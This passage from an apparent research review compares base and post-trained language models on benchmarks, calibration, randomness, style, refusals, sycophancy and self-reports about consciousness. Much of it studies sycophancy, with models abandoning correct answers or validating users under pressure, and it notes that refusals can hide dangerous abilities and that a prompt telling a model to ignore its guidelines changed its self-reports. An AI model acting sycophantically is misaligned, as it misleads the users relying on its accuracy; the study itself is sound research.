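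The base models also did better on MedCalc, a test of clinical calculations. They led in six of the eight pairs when the prompt had no worked examples, by 6.8 points for Llama 3 70B and 6.1 for Kimi K2. They led in seven pairs when the prompt had one worked example, and Llama 3 70B's lead grew to 19.1 points. The sampling was just as uneven here, and some of the published figures look like copying errors. Two different base models have identical scores in six of the seven categories, and the one-example scores of the smallest Qwen3 base model exactly match the no-example scores of one with 8 billion weights.

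Math-Perturb Hard alters problems from Math-500 so that a memorized method no longer works. The tuned Llama 3 70B fell from 59.8% on the original problems to 22.2% on the altered ones, and Kimi K2 fell from 94.2% to 76.3%. Munjal and colleagues take these drops as a sign of limited generalization in tuned models. But they give no base model scores on the altered problems, so the base models may have fallen just as far. The scores also depend on the grading program. The tuned Qwen3 14B dropped by 38 points with one program and by 16 with another. On the original problems, its base version scored 10.8 points higher than the tuned one with the first program and 0.8 points higher with the second.

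These results are weak evidence that tuning removes mathematical ability, but better evidence against concluding from a tuned model's failure that its base model lacks an ability. Someone who saw only the tuned Llama 3 70B's score of 58% would have badly underestimated the base model, which could solve 91% of the problems within 20 tries.

### Comparisons that tuned models win

Tuned models do better on other tests. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) tested what models know about the US population, such as how likely a person of a given age, sex and income is to have diabetes. A score of 100 means the model's probabilities match the survey data as closely as sampling error allows, and 0 means they are no better than an uninformed guess. In all five pairs of base and tuned models, the tuned model's average score over 94 tasks was at least as high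 as the base model's. Tuning raised the scores on a number of tasks from zero and lowered the scores on a few, mainly for the DeepSeek and Gemma 3 models.

This result does not show that the base models knew less. The prompts labeled the possible answers with letters, a format some base models handle badly until they have practiced it. Scores were also low, with the best model averaging 33 out of 100 on these tasks. Since no score can fall below zero, two models that both score zero may still differ in what they know.

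*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) found that whether base or tuned Qwen3 models did better depended on the task. In one task, models completed sentences in which a small word depends on a later one. For example, "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an", because the word after it is "accountant". Among models with at least 1.7 billion weights, the base versions chose "an" in such cases slightly more often than the tuned ones. In another task, some dogs leave and one remains, so "Now there" should continue with "is". The larger tuned models chose "is" far more reliably than their base versions.

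The base models could do the subtraction, however. They gave the right number of dogs even when the prompt already contained the wrong verb. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the sentences about jobs resemble pretraining text, while those about dogs involve math, which tuning emphasizes.

### Mixing base and tuned weights

If tuning helps with some tasks and hurts with others, a model partway between the two versions might do better than either. İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, tested this with partial adaptation, a method that needs no training. For base weights $W_B$ and tuned weights $W_I$, the blended model has weights

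$$W_\lambda = W_B + \lambda\,(W_I - W_B).$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives the base model and setting it to 1 gives the tuned one. If a weight is 0.20 in the base model and 0.28 in the tuned model, it is 0.25 when $\lambda$ is 5/8.

İrsoy and colleagues tried nine values of $\lambda$ on 18 pairs of models. They measured few-shot performance on 21 datasets covering tasks such as classifying text and finding answers in a passage. They also used AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model compares the tested model's answers to open-ended requests with those of a version of GPT-4.

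| Model | Base, few-shot | Tuned, few-shot | Best blend, few-shot | Best $\lambda$ | Blend's AlpacaEval win rate, compared with tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 64.8 | 60.9 | 65.9 | 2/8 | −16.6 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.4 | 58.3 | 61.9 | 4/8 | −15.8 points |
| OLMo 2 7B | 55.7 | 55.4 | 57.9 | 4/8 | −10.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.3 | 61.2 | 62.4 | 5/8 | −5.6 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.0 | 70.0 | 71.4 | 5/8 | −0.9 points |

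The fully tuned model was never the best at few-shot tasks. A blend beat both versions in 17 of the 18 pairs, and the base model came first in the other. The gains were modest, at most 2.5 points over the better of the two versions, and are probably a little inflated, because the researchers chose the best $\lambda$ on the same tests they report. The blends often lost more at following open-ended requests than they gained at few-shot tasks. The trade-off was better for some large models. With $\lambda$ at 5/8, Llama 2 70B's few-shot score was 5.9% higher than the tuned model's, with a relative loss of at most 1% in its win rate.

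Base models beat their tuned versions in half the pairs. The base version did better in every Llama 2 and Llama 3 pair, and the tuned version did better in every Llama pair from 3.1 onwards. Newer post-training may therefore harm few-shot performance less, so older results about what tuning weakens may not apply to current models.

Blending uses no new training data, so the two sets of weights must already contain whatever produces the higher score. The tuned model may still have had the ability and failed to use it, or it may have lost the ability and blending restored it from the base weights. The experiment doesn't show which happened, and no one outside the company can try it on a model whose base version is unreleased.

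### Confidence that stops matching accuracy

Tuning can make a model more accurate while making its confidence less informative. A model is well calibrated if, among the answers to which it gives a probability of 70%, about 70% are right. Researchers often sort a model's predictions into groups $B_m$ with similar confidence and compute the expected calibration error,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|,$$

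where $N$ is the number of predictions. If a model is always 90% confident and right 70% of the time, the error is 20 points.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 is the best-known early source for the finding that base models are well calibrated and that post-training worsens their calibration. But its tuned model used a chat template, so either the training or the template could have been responsible. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) separated the two effects. They tested six tuned models on MMLU's multiple-choice exam questions, both with a template and with the plain text they gave the base models.

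| Model | Accuracy: base | Accuracy: tuned, with template | Error: base | Error: tuned, plain text | Error: tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |

On average, tuning raised the calibration error by 13.1 points and the template added 2.7, so most of the change comes from the weights. The change varies greatly between models. A tester who found the tuned Gemma 3 4B badly overconfident would be wrong to assume the same of its base model.

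The template also affected how confident tuned models were in an answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed the models an answer and asked how likely it was to be right. The models were more confident when the answer appeared in the assistant's turn than when it appeared in the user's turn, by 16 to 27 points on average depending on how the question was asked. This may also affect how readily a model changes its answer when a user objects.

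*Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports across different tuning datasets that instruction tuning alone can make models overconfident. Label smoothing, which trains the model to leave a little probability for tokens other than the one in the example, reduced this overconfidence with almost no effect on accuracy.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured calibration when models answer in their own words. They sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and took the share of samples in the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models were well calibrated by this measure when they answered in a word or a sentence, though nobody had trained them for it. Models tuned with reinforcement learning were not reliably calibrated.

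Their explanation starts from the pretraining loss. Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 70% in cases where that answer is right 60% of the time. Treating each question as simply right or wrong, its average loss is

$$-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 \approx 0.696.$$

Lowering the probability to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673. Pretraining tends to make such easy improvements, provided the model can predict before it starts writing how likely it is to end up with each answer. That is hard when the answer comes after a long chain of reasoning, and base models lost their calibration when they reasoned step by step. So base models may be poorly calibrated on some tasks.

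Later training often lacks this pressure towards calibrated probabilities. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give zero for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

The direction of the effect also depends on the measure. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) compares how uncertain a model is about the text it generates with how well it predicts text written by people. Tuning seems to reduce the mismatch between the two in most model families, but not in Llama 3, possibly because of a technical problem with its tokenizer. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), however, reports that rewording a question changes the answers of Llama 2's chat version more than those of its base version.

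### Less varied answers

Some tasks require a model to be unpredictable. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked Llama 3.1's base model and four tuned versions of it for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The tuned versions strongly favoured 7, and their choices were roughly ten times as far from an even spread as the base model's. The base model also chose 7 most often, so the preference probably came from pretraining, perhaps because people favour 7 too, and tuning greatly strengthened it.

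When asked for ten such numbers in a row, the base model most often produced three repeats, as truly random lists do. The tuned versions most often produced none. This spread their answers more evenly across the numbers, so a test that only counted how often each number appeared could have rated some tuned versions as more random than the base model.

West and Potts also had the models play games against a program that was given the probability of each possible move and always countered the most likely one. In hide and seek, the program looked in the model's most probable hiding place. The table shows wins minus losses, as a percentage of rounds, for models with 70 billion weights. Tülu 3 is the Allen Institute's post-training recipe, which applies SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in that order.

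| Model | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0.0 | 71.4 |
| Llama 3.1 base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu 3, all stages | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

Comparing the Tülu versions shows which training stages caused the loss, which a finished model alone could not show. In hide and seek, SFT lowered the score by 45 points and DPO by another 36, while reinforcement learning made little further difference. Instruction tuning therefore caused much of the drop, but not all of it.

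The researchers also held small contests in which people compared poems about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four subjects but never the most pleasant, and readers liked its poems least overall. Preference optimization could therefore easily push a model away from this kind of originality. But each model had only five poems on each subject, so the result is suggestive at best.

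Reduced variety can also hide abilities. A tuned model that starts with the same mistake on every try gains little from 100 tries, while its base model may find the answer with a different approach. This could explain part of the fall in pass@256 that Yue and colleagues saw during reinforcement learning.

### Imitating other writers

A base model has learned to continue all sorts of text, so it should be good at imitating a writer's style. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, gave models the first 500 words of human-written texts and compared the models' continuations with the real ones. They scored both on six established dimensions of style, such as how narrative a text is, calculated from 67 features of grammar and vocabulary.

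In English, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B wrote the continuations closest to the originals. They differed from the originals about as much as the two halves of a human text differ from each other. The tuned version failed completely on some texts. The task suited the base models better, because tuned models tended to treat the passage as a problem to solve, for instance by summarizing or rating it. The researchers therefore had to add an instruction to continue in the same style.

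Base models lost this advantage in Czech, where most were unusable because they repeated fragments or switched to English. When the researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the long system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) that ChatGPT had used, its style was closer to that of newer OpenAI models than to its own style with a short prompt. Some apparent effects of tuning on style may therefore come from the system prompt.

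Psycholinguists compare a language model's next-word probabilities with the time people spend reading each word, because readers tend to slow down at words they did not expect. Tuning changes those probabilities, so a base model may predict reading times well even if its tuned version does not.

### When a model refuses

A refusal is scored as a failure, but it doesn't show whether the model could have answered correctly. Suppose a tuned model refuses 40 of 100 chemistry questions and gets 54 of the other 60 right. Its score is 54%, but its true level could be anywhere from 54% to 94%, depending on how many of the refused questions it could have answered correctly. Its 90% accuracy on the questions it answered may not apply to the refused ones, which were probably the most dangerous and may be harder or easier than the rest.

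The difference between refusing and being unable matters most when developers test whether a model could help someone do serious harm, because post-training teaches it to decline such requests. Developers therefore also test versions trained to refuse less. If such a version succeeds, the released model's refusals were hiding an ability that a user might reach with a cleverly worded prompt. If it tries and fails, that is better evidence of inability than a refusal, though a different prompt or more attempts might still change the result.

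Testing the base model may not reveal an ability. The model may ignore the question or answer poorly without a suitable prompt, and Hewitt and colleagues found that even base models sometimes refuse. A version trained to refuse less often will answer more readily, but its success does not show that the ability came from pretraining. That version may also have had the rest of the released model's post-training, which could have supplied the ability.

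## Tracing a behaviour to its training stage: sycophancy

Sycophancy means sacrificing accuracy to go along with a user's view or wish. For example, a sycophantic model may drop a correct answer because the user suggests a wrong one. Many researchers attribute sycophancy to preference optimization, because people often prefer responses that agree with them and a model trained on their choices could learn to agree. Tests of models at different stages of training have given conflicting results, partly because they measure different things.

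### Conflicting early results

In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic gave models a short biography in which a user stated an opinion, then asked the models which side they took. Large pretrained models already tended to agree with the user, and RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency, as Yao, Parihar and colleagues recount in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026).

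Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, ran the same kind of test on Google's PaLM models and their instruction-tuned versions, Flan-PaLM. The smallest tuned model repeated the user's opinion 26% more often than its base model. Agreement also increased with size, rising by 19.8% from the PaLM model with 8 billion weights to the one with 62 billion. The researchers suggest that the tuning data may not have distinguished a user's opinions from their instructions, so the models learned to follow both. They describe the Anthropic result in two ways, writing at one point that RLHF increased sycophancy and at another that it sometimes did.

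The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist then tested OpenAI's base models on Anthropic's questions about language research. According to Yao and colleagues, these models showed little or no sycophancy, and only later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with users.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) is usually cited as evidence that preference optimization causes sycophancy. In one experiment, a 52-billion-parameter model was trained by reinforcement learning against a preference model. Its feedback and answers increasingly slanted towards the user's views during training, but how often it repeated users' mistakes showed no clear trend. Reinforcement learning can evidently add sycophancy, but the increase does not show how sycophantic the model was before that stage.

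### Gap, push and flip

Most of these studies count how often a model's answer matches the user's or changes to match it. Yao and colleagues point out that such a count combines how strongly a suggestion influences the model with how firmly the model held its answer beforehand. To separate the two, they gave models each multiple-choice question once alone and once after a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and measured the probability the model assigned to each option's letter.

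Let $a$ be the model's own answer to the question alone and $x$ the option the sentence suggests. With $p_0$ for probabilities before the suggestion and $p_s$ for those after it,

$$\text{gap}_0 = \ln \frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(x)}, \qquad \text{gap}_s = \ln \frac{p_s(a)}{p_s(x)}, \qquad \text{push} = \text{gap}_0 - \text{gap}_s.$$

The gap is the lead of the model's own answer, and the push is how much of that lead the suggestion removes. A flip occurs when $x$ becomes the model's top answer, which requires a push at least as large as the original gap.

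In an invented example, a base model and its tuned version both correctly answer a question with two options, and the user suggests the wrong option.

| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer, question alone | 70% | 99% |
| Gap | 0.85 | 4.60 |
| Push | 1.20 | 3.00 |
| Gap after the suggestion | −0.35 | 1.60 |
| Probability of the right answer after the suggestion | 41% | 83% |
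| Flip | Yes | No |

The suggestion multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by about 3 in the base model and by about 20 in the tuned one. Yet only the base model changes its answer, because the tuned model started out much surer of the right one. Counting changed answers would therefore make the tuned model look less sycophantic. The same confidence in a wrong answer would have kept a user from correcting it.

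### Claims in the prompt and objections in conversation

Yao and colleagues measured all this in 13 checkpoints, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, from five lineages: OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3 (which starts from the Llama 3.1 base model), Qwen2.5 and Mistral. OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 have separate checkpoints after SFT and DPO. The questions came from four datasets, including MMLU and TruthfulQA. Forty sentences each named an answer option, and they varied in who made the claim, how reliable that person was and how strongly they put it.

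Post-training increased the top answer's typical lead over the second-ranked option by a factor of 2 to 20, while accuracy on three of the four datasets changed by only a few points. This fits the earlier evidence that tuning makes models overconfident. Model size made little difference, and a Llama 3.1 base model with 70 billion weights had a smaller lead than the tuned version with 8 billion. When a claim came with the question, the tuned models changed their answers less often than their base models, although the claims shifted their weighting of the options at least as much.

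Every base model moved towards claims in the prompt, and the claims with the most influence were largely the same as for its released, tuned version. The researchers checked ten comparisons, such as whether a professor's statement pushes the model more than that of a stranger who is nearly always wrong. The base and released models agreed on the direction in 196 of 200 cases across the lineages and datasets. A user who insisted on an answer generally had more influence than a professor who simply stated it. In OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, post-training widened the gap in influence between the strongest and weakest suggestions several-fold, while in the Llama family the gap stayed about the same.

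Merely mentioning an option accounts for much of the effect that Yao and colleagues attribute to deference learned in pretraining. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" doesn't endorse B, but it had between half and all of the effect of the professor's statement. In the base models, the unreliable stranger had about as much influence as this bare mention. The professor or the user added only about one more unit of log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 2.7. Base models therefore give some weight to who makes a claim, but less than the word "deference" suggests. Models discounted unreliable sources only after post-training.

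The results were different when the user objected after the model had answered. One objection was "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", which gives no reason and names no alternative. The three base models that could be measured mostly kept their correct answers. They dropped almost none of the answers they were most certain of and at most 20% at any other level of certainty, except that Qwen2.5 dropped more of its less certain answers. Qwen2.5 may differ because its pretraining probably included instruction data. Released models dropped between 6 and 52% of the answers they were most certain of and more than half of those they were least certain of.

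When the user instead replied "I think the answer is B", the post-trained models switched on 61 to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly. The same sentence flipped only 12 to 52% when it came before the question. Most of these models gave up firm answers almost as readily as weak ones, so the reply worked more like an instruction than evidence. Qwen2.5 Instruct was an exception and kept about three quarters of its firmest answers. The Llama 3.1 base model also switched about half the time, so whether base models give way in conversation depends on whether the user names another answer.

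### Three benchmarks across three training pipelines

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used three existing benchmarks with longer, more natural answers. In SycEval, the model answers math and medical questions, then receives a rebuttal in favour of a wrong answer. The score is the share of rebuttals that turn a right answer into a wrong one. The opinion test uses Anthropic's biographies, with 50% as the neutral score. ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy, such as comforting users who ask for advice and need to hear that they are at fault.

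| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference optimization | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
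| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In all nine comparisons, the SFT checkpoint scored at least 92% as high as the checkpoint after preference optimization. Preference optimization raised the score in only four, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that it is probably not the main cause of sycophancy.

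The 92% figure overstates the case because it compares total scores rather than what each stage added. On the opinion test, Tülu 3 gained 12.7 points from SFT and another 7.2 from DPO, so DPO accounted for more than a third of the rise. For Olmo 3, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards added the most, 11.7 points, compared with 8.0 from SFT and 2.2 from DPO. Most of SmolLM3's increase came before SFT, during mid-training.

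The ELEPHANT average also omits some measures that DPO changed. On posts by people whom online readers had judged to be in the wrong, DPO raised the share of responses that avoided direct guidance by 18 points in Olmo 3 and 16 points in Tülu 3. Olmo 3 also accepted the poster's framing of events 17 points less often after DPO. So preference optimization can change which kind of sycophancy a model shows while its average score barely moves. Still, SFT had a far larger effect than DPO on how often the models comforted users. In Olmo 3, it raised the share of responses that validated these posters' feelings from 5% to 74%.

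Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activations that separates agreeing answers from disagreeing ones, and measured how strongly each dataset activated it. Preference data scored higher than SFT data only for Olmo 3. For every model, the four highest-scoring datasets came from SFT, which also used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training.

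This part of the case is weak. The highest-scoring datasets for Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 consist of math problems about invented people, so the direction may respond to something other than sycophancy. The number of examples is also a poor measure of a stage's influence, because preference optimization trains on the difference between two responses. In all three families, the preferred responses scored higher on this direction than the rejected ones.

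### Why base models look sycophantic in one study and not in another

SycEval rated every base model as more sycophantic than its SFT version, whereas Yao and colleagues found that base models mostly keep their answers when a user objects. Differences between the tests probably explain most of this disagreement. Every SycEval rebuttal names a wrong answer, and many add a claim of expertise, an argument or an invented citation. Half of the rebuttals come before the question, so they test how a model responds to a claim in the prompt, and Yao and colleagues also found that base models give way to such claims. Llama 3.1 8B, a base model that both studies tested, switched its answer on about half of the questions when a user named an alternative in Yao and colleagues' study, and on 59% of SycEval's rebuttals.

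The prompt format may also have raised the base models' scores. When a rebuttal followed an answer, Yang and colleagues gave base models a plain transcript ending with the label "Revised Answer:". Text after such a label is likely to contain a new answer, whether or not the objection was sound. The prompts for models with a chat template did not include this label.

Free-form answers create another problem, because a base model may simply make a mistake when it reworks a math question. A language model graded both answers, and any change from right to wrong counted as sycophancy. The results by subject suggest that such mistakes affected the rates. In Tülu 3, SFT cut the rate on math from 55 to 28% but raised it on medical questions from 61 to 80%. SmolLM3 showed the same pattern, and Olmo 3's medical rate rose slightly. The overall fall after SFT therefore came entirely from math, where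 tuned models may just be less likely to make a mistake on the second attempt.

Base models also produced many malformed responses. Yang and colleagues cut off SycEval answers at the point where a model began writing its own questions. On ELEPHANT, only 15 to 48% of base responses, depending on the model and the dataset, were coherent and addressed the user's situation. The base scores in the table come from this minority, which may not represent how the models usually respond.

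The difference between claims and objections does not explain every conflict between the findings. Yao and colleagues cite an experiment in which base models with 3 to 4 billion weights abandoned their answers about half the time under a bare challenge. The difference also does not explain the result for OpenAI's base models, because nostalgebraist used the same kind of opinion question as Anthropic. The three open base models that Yang and colleagues tested sided with the user about 72% of the time, which is closer to Anthropic's finding.

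### How much a model gives way, and on which questions

A fair test has to account for answers that a model would have changed anyway. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, did this with 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, 504 of them from partway through pretraining. They showed a model a short account of something a person had done, followed by a verdict that the action was wrong or acceptable. The researchers wrote this first verdict themselves and tried both versions. Next came an opposing opinion, a bare challenge or a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict. They defined capitulation as

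$$S = P(\text{change} \mid \text{pressure}) - P(\text{change} \mid \text{neutral remark}).$$

The subtraction matters a lot for base models. At the end of its first pretraining stage, Olmo 3 7B dropped the planted verdict 46% of the time after a neutral remark. This is partly unsurprising because the model had not generated the verdict itself. SycEval has no neutral-remark control, so its scores may include a lot of ordinary instability.

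In most lineages, models already gave way under pressure before post-training. For Olmo 3 7B, $S$ under an opposing opinion rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within the first 2,000 steps of mid-training, when instruction data entered the mixture. K2-Horizon 3.7B gave way from the earliest checkpoint available. In Apertus 8B, by contrast, $S$ stayed low until SFT raised it from 0.10 to 0.27. The timing in Olmo 3 suggests that the instruction data caused the rise, but other parts of the mixture changed at the same time. Olmo 3 also shows that a base model can have a behaviour that did not come from ordinary text.

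Later training raised sycophancy in some models and lowered it in others, typically by about 0.11 between the base and released models. It had much more effect on which questions a model gave way on. For example, one account described someone who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. When the user opposed the planted verdict, the chance that Hermes 3 would drop it rose from 12% to 94%. For Meta's tuned model, which has the same Llama 3.1 8B base, it rose only from 49% to 60%.

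Huang and Cai tested whether earlier checkpoints could predict this pattern, after accounting for the verdicts that each checkpoint dropped without pressure. For Tülu 3 8B, the checkpoint after preference optimization removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, while a model tuned from the same base by another developer removed only 19%. For six released models trained with SFT and DPO, the base model removed at most 15%. A tuned model's weak spots are therefore a poor guide to its base model's, even when the two are equally sycophantic on average. The base model was a much better predictor for Olmo 3 versions that went straight to reinforcement learning, removing 33 to 94% of the error.

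### Shared attention heads and early persona directions

If base models already respond to claims in the prompt, tuning may reuse parts of the network that pretraining built. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, looked for those parts in Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the model on a question, then on the same question with a false claim added. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from the run without the claim into the run with it. If this moved the model back towards its original answer, the head had helped carry the claim's influence.

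One group of attention heads, in the lower half of the network, carried the claim. Another, in the upper half, retrieved whichever answer the model was about to give. The base and tuned models shared seven of the ten most influential heads in the lower group and nine of the ten in the upper group. The upper group had almost the same effect in both models, but the lower group had more than twice the effect in the tuned model.

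Chen and colleagues conclude that post-training amplifies a mechanism that the base model already had. The overlap supports the claim that the base model had the mechanism. The amplification is less certain, because they measured each head's share of the total shift, and a head's share can double without any change in the total. Yao and colleagues found that post-training changed the pushes in the Llama family very little. The comparison also used the statement "The answer is", followed by a letter, so it shows how the models handle a claim but not whether they defer to a user.

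When the user asked only "Are you sure?", the model relied on a largely different set of heads, some of which appeared to suppress its original answer. Only four of the ten most influential heads were the same as when the user named an answer. This fits the idea that the two behaviours have different origins, but the researchers tested only tuned models, so they could not show when those heads took on the role.

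A model's activations can also contain persona directions, which are patterns that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. Adding one to the activations strengthens that trait in the model's responses. Yao and colleagues report that Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found a sycophancy direction very early in Olmo 3's pretraining and again in the post-trained model. According to Huang and Cai, directions taken from early checkpoints could still steer post-trained models. A base model can therefore represent sycophancy long before it behaves as a sycophantic assistant, just as it can represent a rude character without being rude by default.

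### What the evidence supports for each stage

The case that sycophancy comes from pretraining is strongest when the model agrees with a claim in the prompt. If a tuned model moves towards an answer that its prompt suggests, its base model probably does too, though perhaps by a different amount. This inference does not extend to a tuned model that drops its answer when a user merely objects.

SFT is the most likely source of sycophancy in response to such objections, but the direct evidence is limited. Yao and colleagues could test an SFT checkpoint separately only in the OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 lineages. The OLMo 2 base model stopped answering with a letter in the second turn, so the change from base model to SFT can be measured only in Tülu 3. The Tülu 3 SFT checkpoint dropped answers more often than any later checkpoint in that lineage. The evidence that SFT makes models more validating is broader,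 since the increase appeared in all three pipelines that Yang and colleagues tested.

Preference optimization has no consistent effect. When users made bare objections, it made Tülu 3 less likely to drop its answers and OLMo 2 more likely to. Yao and colleagues also cite a study in which this behaviour grew mainly at the preference stage. These results come from small open models and can't rule out a larger role in commercial chatbots, whose preference data is private. Preferences may also enter through SFT, because language models that had already been through preference optimization wrote much of the SFT data in the open pipelines. A model can therefore learn to please users from those models' responses before its own preference training begins.

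The choice of examples may matter more than the stage. Wei and colleagues gave Flan-PaLM models a short extra round of supervised training on claims whose truth had nothing to do with the user's opinion. Before this training, the models would reject the statement that 1 + 1 = 956446, but accept it if the user did. Afterwards, the larger models almost always rejected such statements whatever the user thought, although the training data contained no math. The smallest model instead accepted them every time.

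## What a model says about itself

When asked whether it is conscious, a chatbot will usually reply that it is an AI language model and has no feelings. People quote such replies as evidence about the model, and some developers now collect them. Anthropic, for instance, has committed to interviewing each of its models about its preferences before retiring it. Training produces these replies, as it does sycophancy, so their value as evidence depends partly on which stage of training they came from.

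### Where the denials come from

Šekrst followed the replies through 66 pretraining checkpoints, 34 from Pythia 410M and 32 from OLMo 2 1B, and then through OLMo 2's SFT, DPO and released versions. The models wrote about 90,000 continuations for test prompts fixed in advance. Šekrst also counted phrases in the Pile, which Pythia was trained on and which dates from before chatbots were common, and in Dolma, a newer collection that stood in for OLMo 2's actual pretraining mixture. The table gives occurrences per billion tokens.

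| Phrase | Pile | Dolma | SFT data | Preference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| "I don't have personal opinions" | 0 | 0.04 | 224 | 142 |
| "I don't have feelings" | 2.4 | 2.9 | 175 | 203 |
| "I don't have time" | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

The SFT data contains "as an AI language model" 1,737 times, while Dolma, which is about 4,000 times as large, contains it 742 times. The figures for the preference data include rejected responses as well as preferred ones, so they don't show that raters liked the phrase.

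Šekrst expected the OLMo 2 base model to pick up the standard denial during pretraining because Dolma includes some chatbot transcripts, but the model didn't. One test gave it the words "As an AI language model, I don't have" and compared the probabilities of six possible next words. At the end of the main pretraining stage, "access" had 96% of the six words' combined probability and "feelings" had 0.1%, about what one would expect given how often people write that they don't have access to something. The base model could write dialogue for a talking machine, but 74% of its first-person references to being an AI came when the prompt was a story about a chatbot.

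| OLMo 2 1B | Base | SFT | DPO | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of probability on "feelings" | 0.1% | 24.6% | 23.1% | 21.3% |
| Refers to itself as an AI | 1.8% | 31.1% | 33.5% | 33.8% |
| Affirms, when asked directly | 30.0% | 25.2% | 12.4% | 8.0% |
| Denies, when asked directly | 41.2% | 44.0% | 61.2% | 58.8% |
| Denies, after being told it has no inner life | 53.6% | 96.0% | 92.0% | 92.0% |

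SFT supplied the vocabulary, and preference optimization then halved the remaining affirmations. The last three rows are rough measures. They average over ten questions, including one whose correct answer is "yes" (whether the model is made of parameters). The labels are also imprecise because a program assigned them by looking for words such as "no", which base models use for many reasons.

The released model denied being conscious in 23 of 25 replies to the plain question, but it claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25 when the prompt told it to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly. The SFT checkpoint made that claim in only 3 of 25 replies to the same prompt, so the later stages made the model deny consciousness more often when asked the plain question and claim it more often when told to ignore its guidelines. When asked for a diary entry as itself, the released model described a human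 day 24 times out of 25, with details such as walks by the river and birdsong in the morning.

### Removing the chat template

Šekrst also gave the tuned models the same plain text as the base model, with no chat template. The released model's references to itself as an AI dropped from 33.8% to 5.2%. It answered direct questions affirmatively 32.4% of the time, up from 8.0%, and its rate of denial after being told it had no inner life fell to 48.8%. Both rates were then close to the base model's.

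But this was only a partial return to the base model, since the released model still referred to itself as an AI about three times as often as the base model did. The high probability of "feelings" also appeared without the template, since Šekrst measured it in plain text at every stage. Plain text is unfamiliar to a model tuned on chats, and that may have changed its answers too. A tester without access to a base model therefore can't recover its behavior by leaving out the template, but comparing the two formats shows which self-descriptions depend on the assistant's turn.

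### When a report counts as evidence

Šekrst argues that a statement about oneself is evidence for what it reports only if it meets two conditions. The reference condition requires the "I" in the statement to refer to the system that produced it. The causation condition requires the reported state to have helped cause the statement. A recording of someone saying that it is raining is no evidence about today's weather, even if it is raining, because today's weather did not help cause the recording. The natural test is whether the statement would have been different if the state had been different and the prompt the same.

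Šekrst argues that base models fail the reference condition because their "I" belongs to whichever character the text has introduced. Šekrst doesn't claim that tuned models fail it, since the "I" in an assistant's turn could be taken to mean the deployed system. The case against tuned models concerns causation. A rater comparing two responses can't see the model's internal states, so preference training would reward the same denials of feelings even if the model had them.

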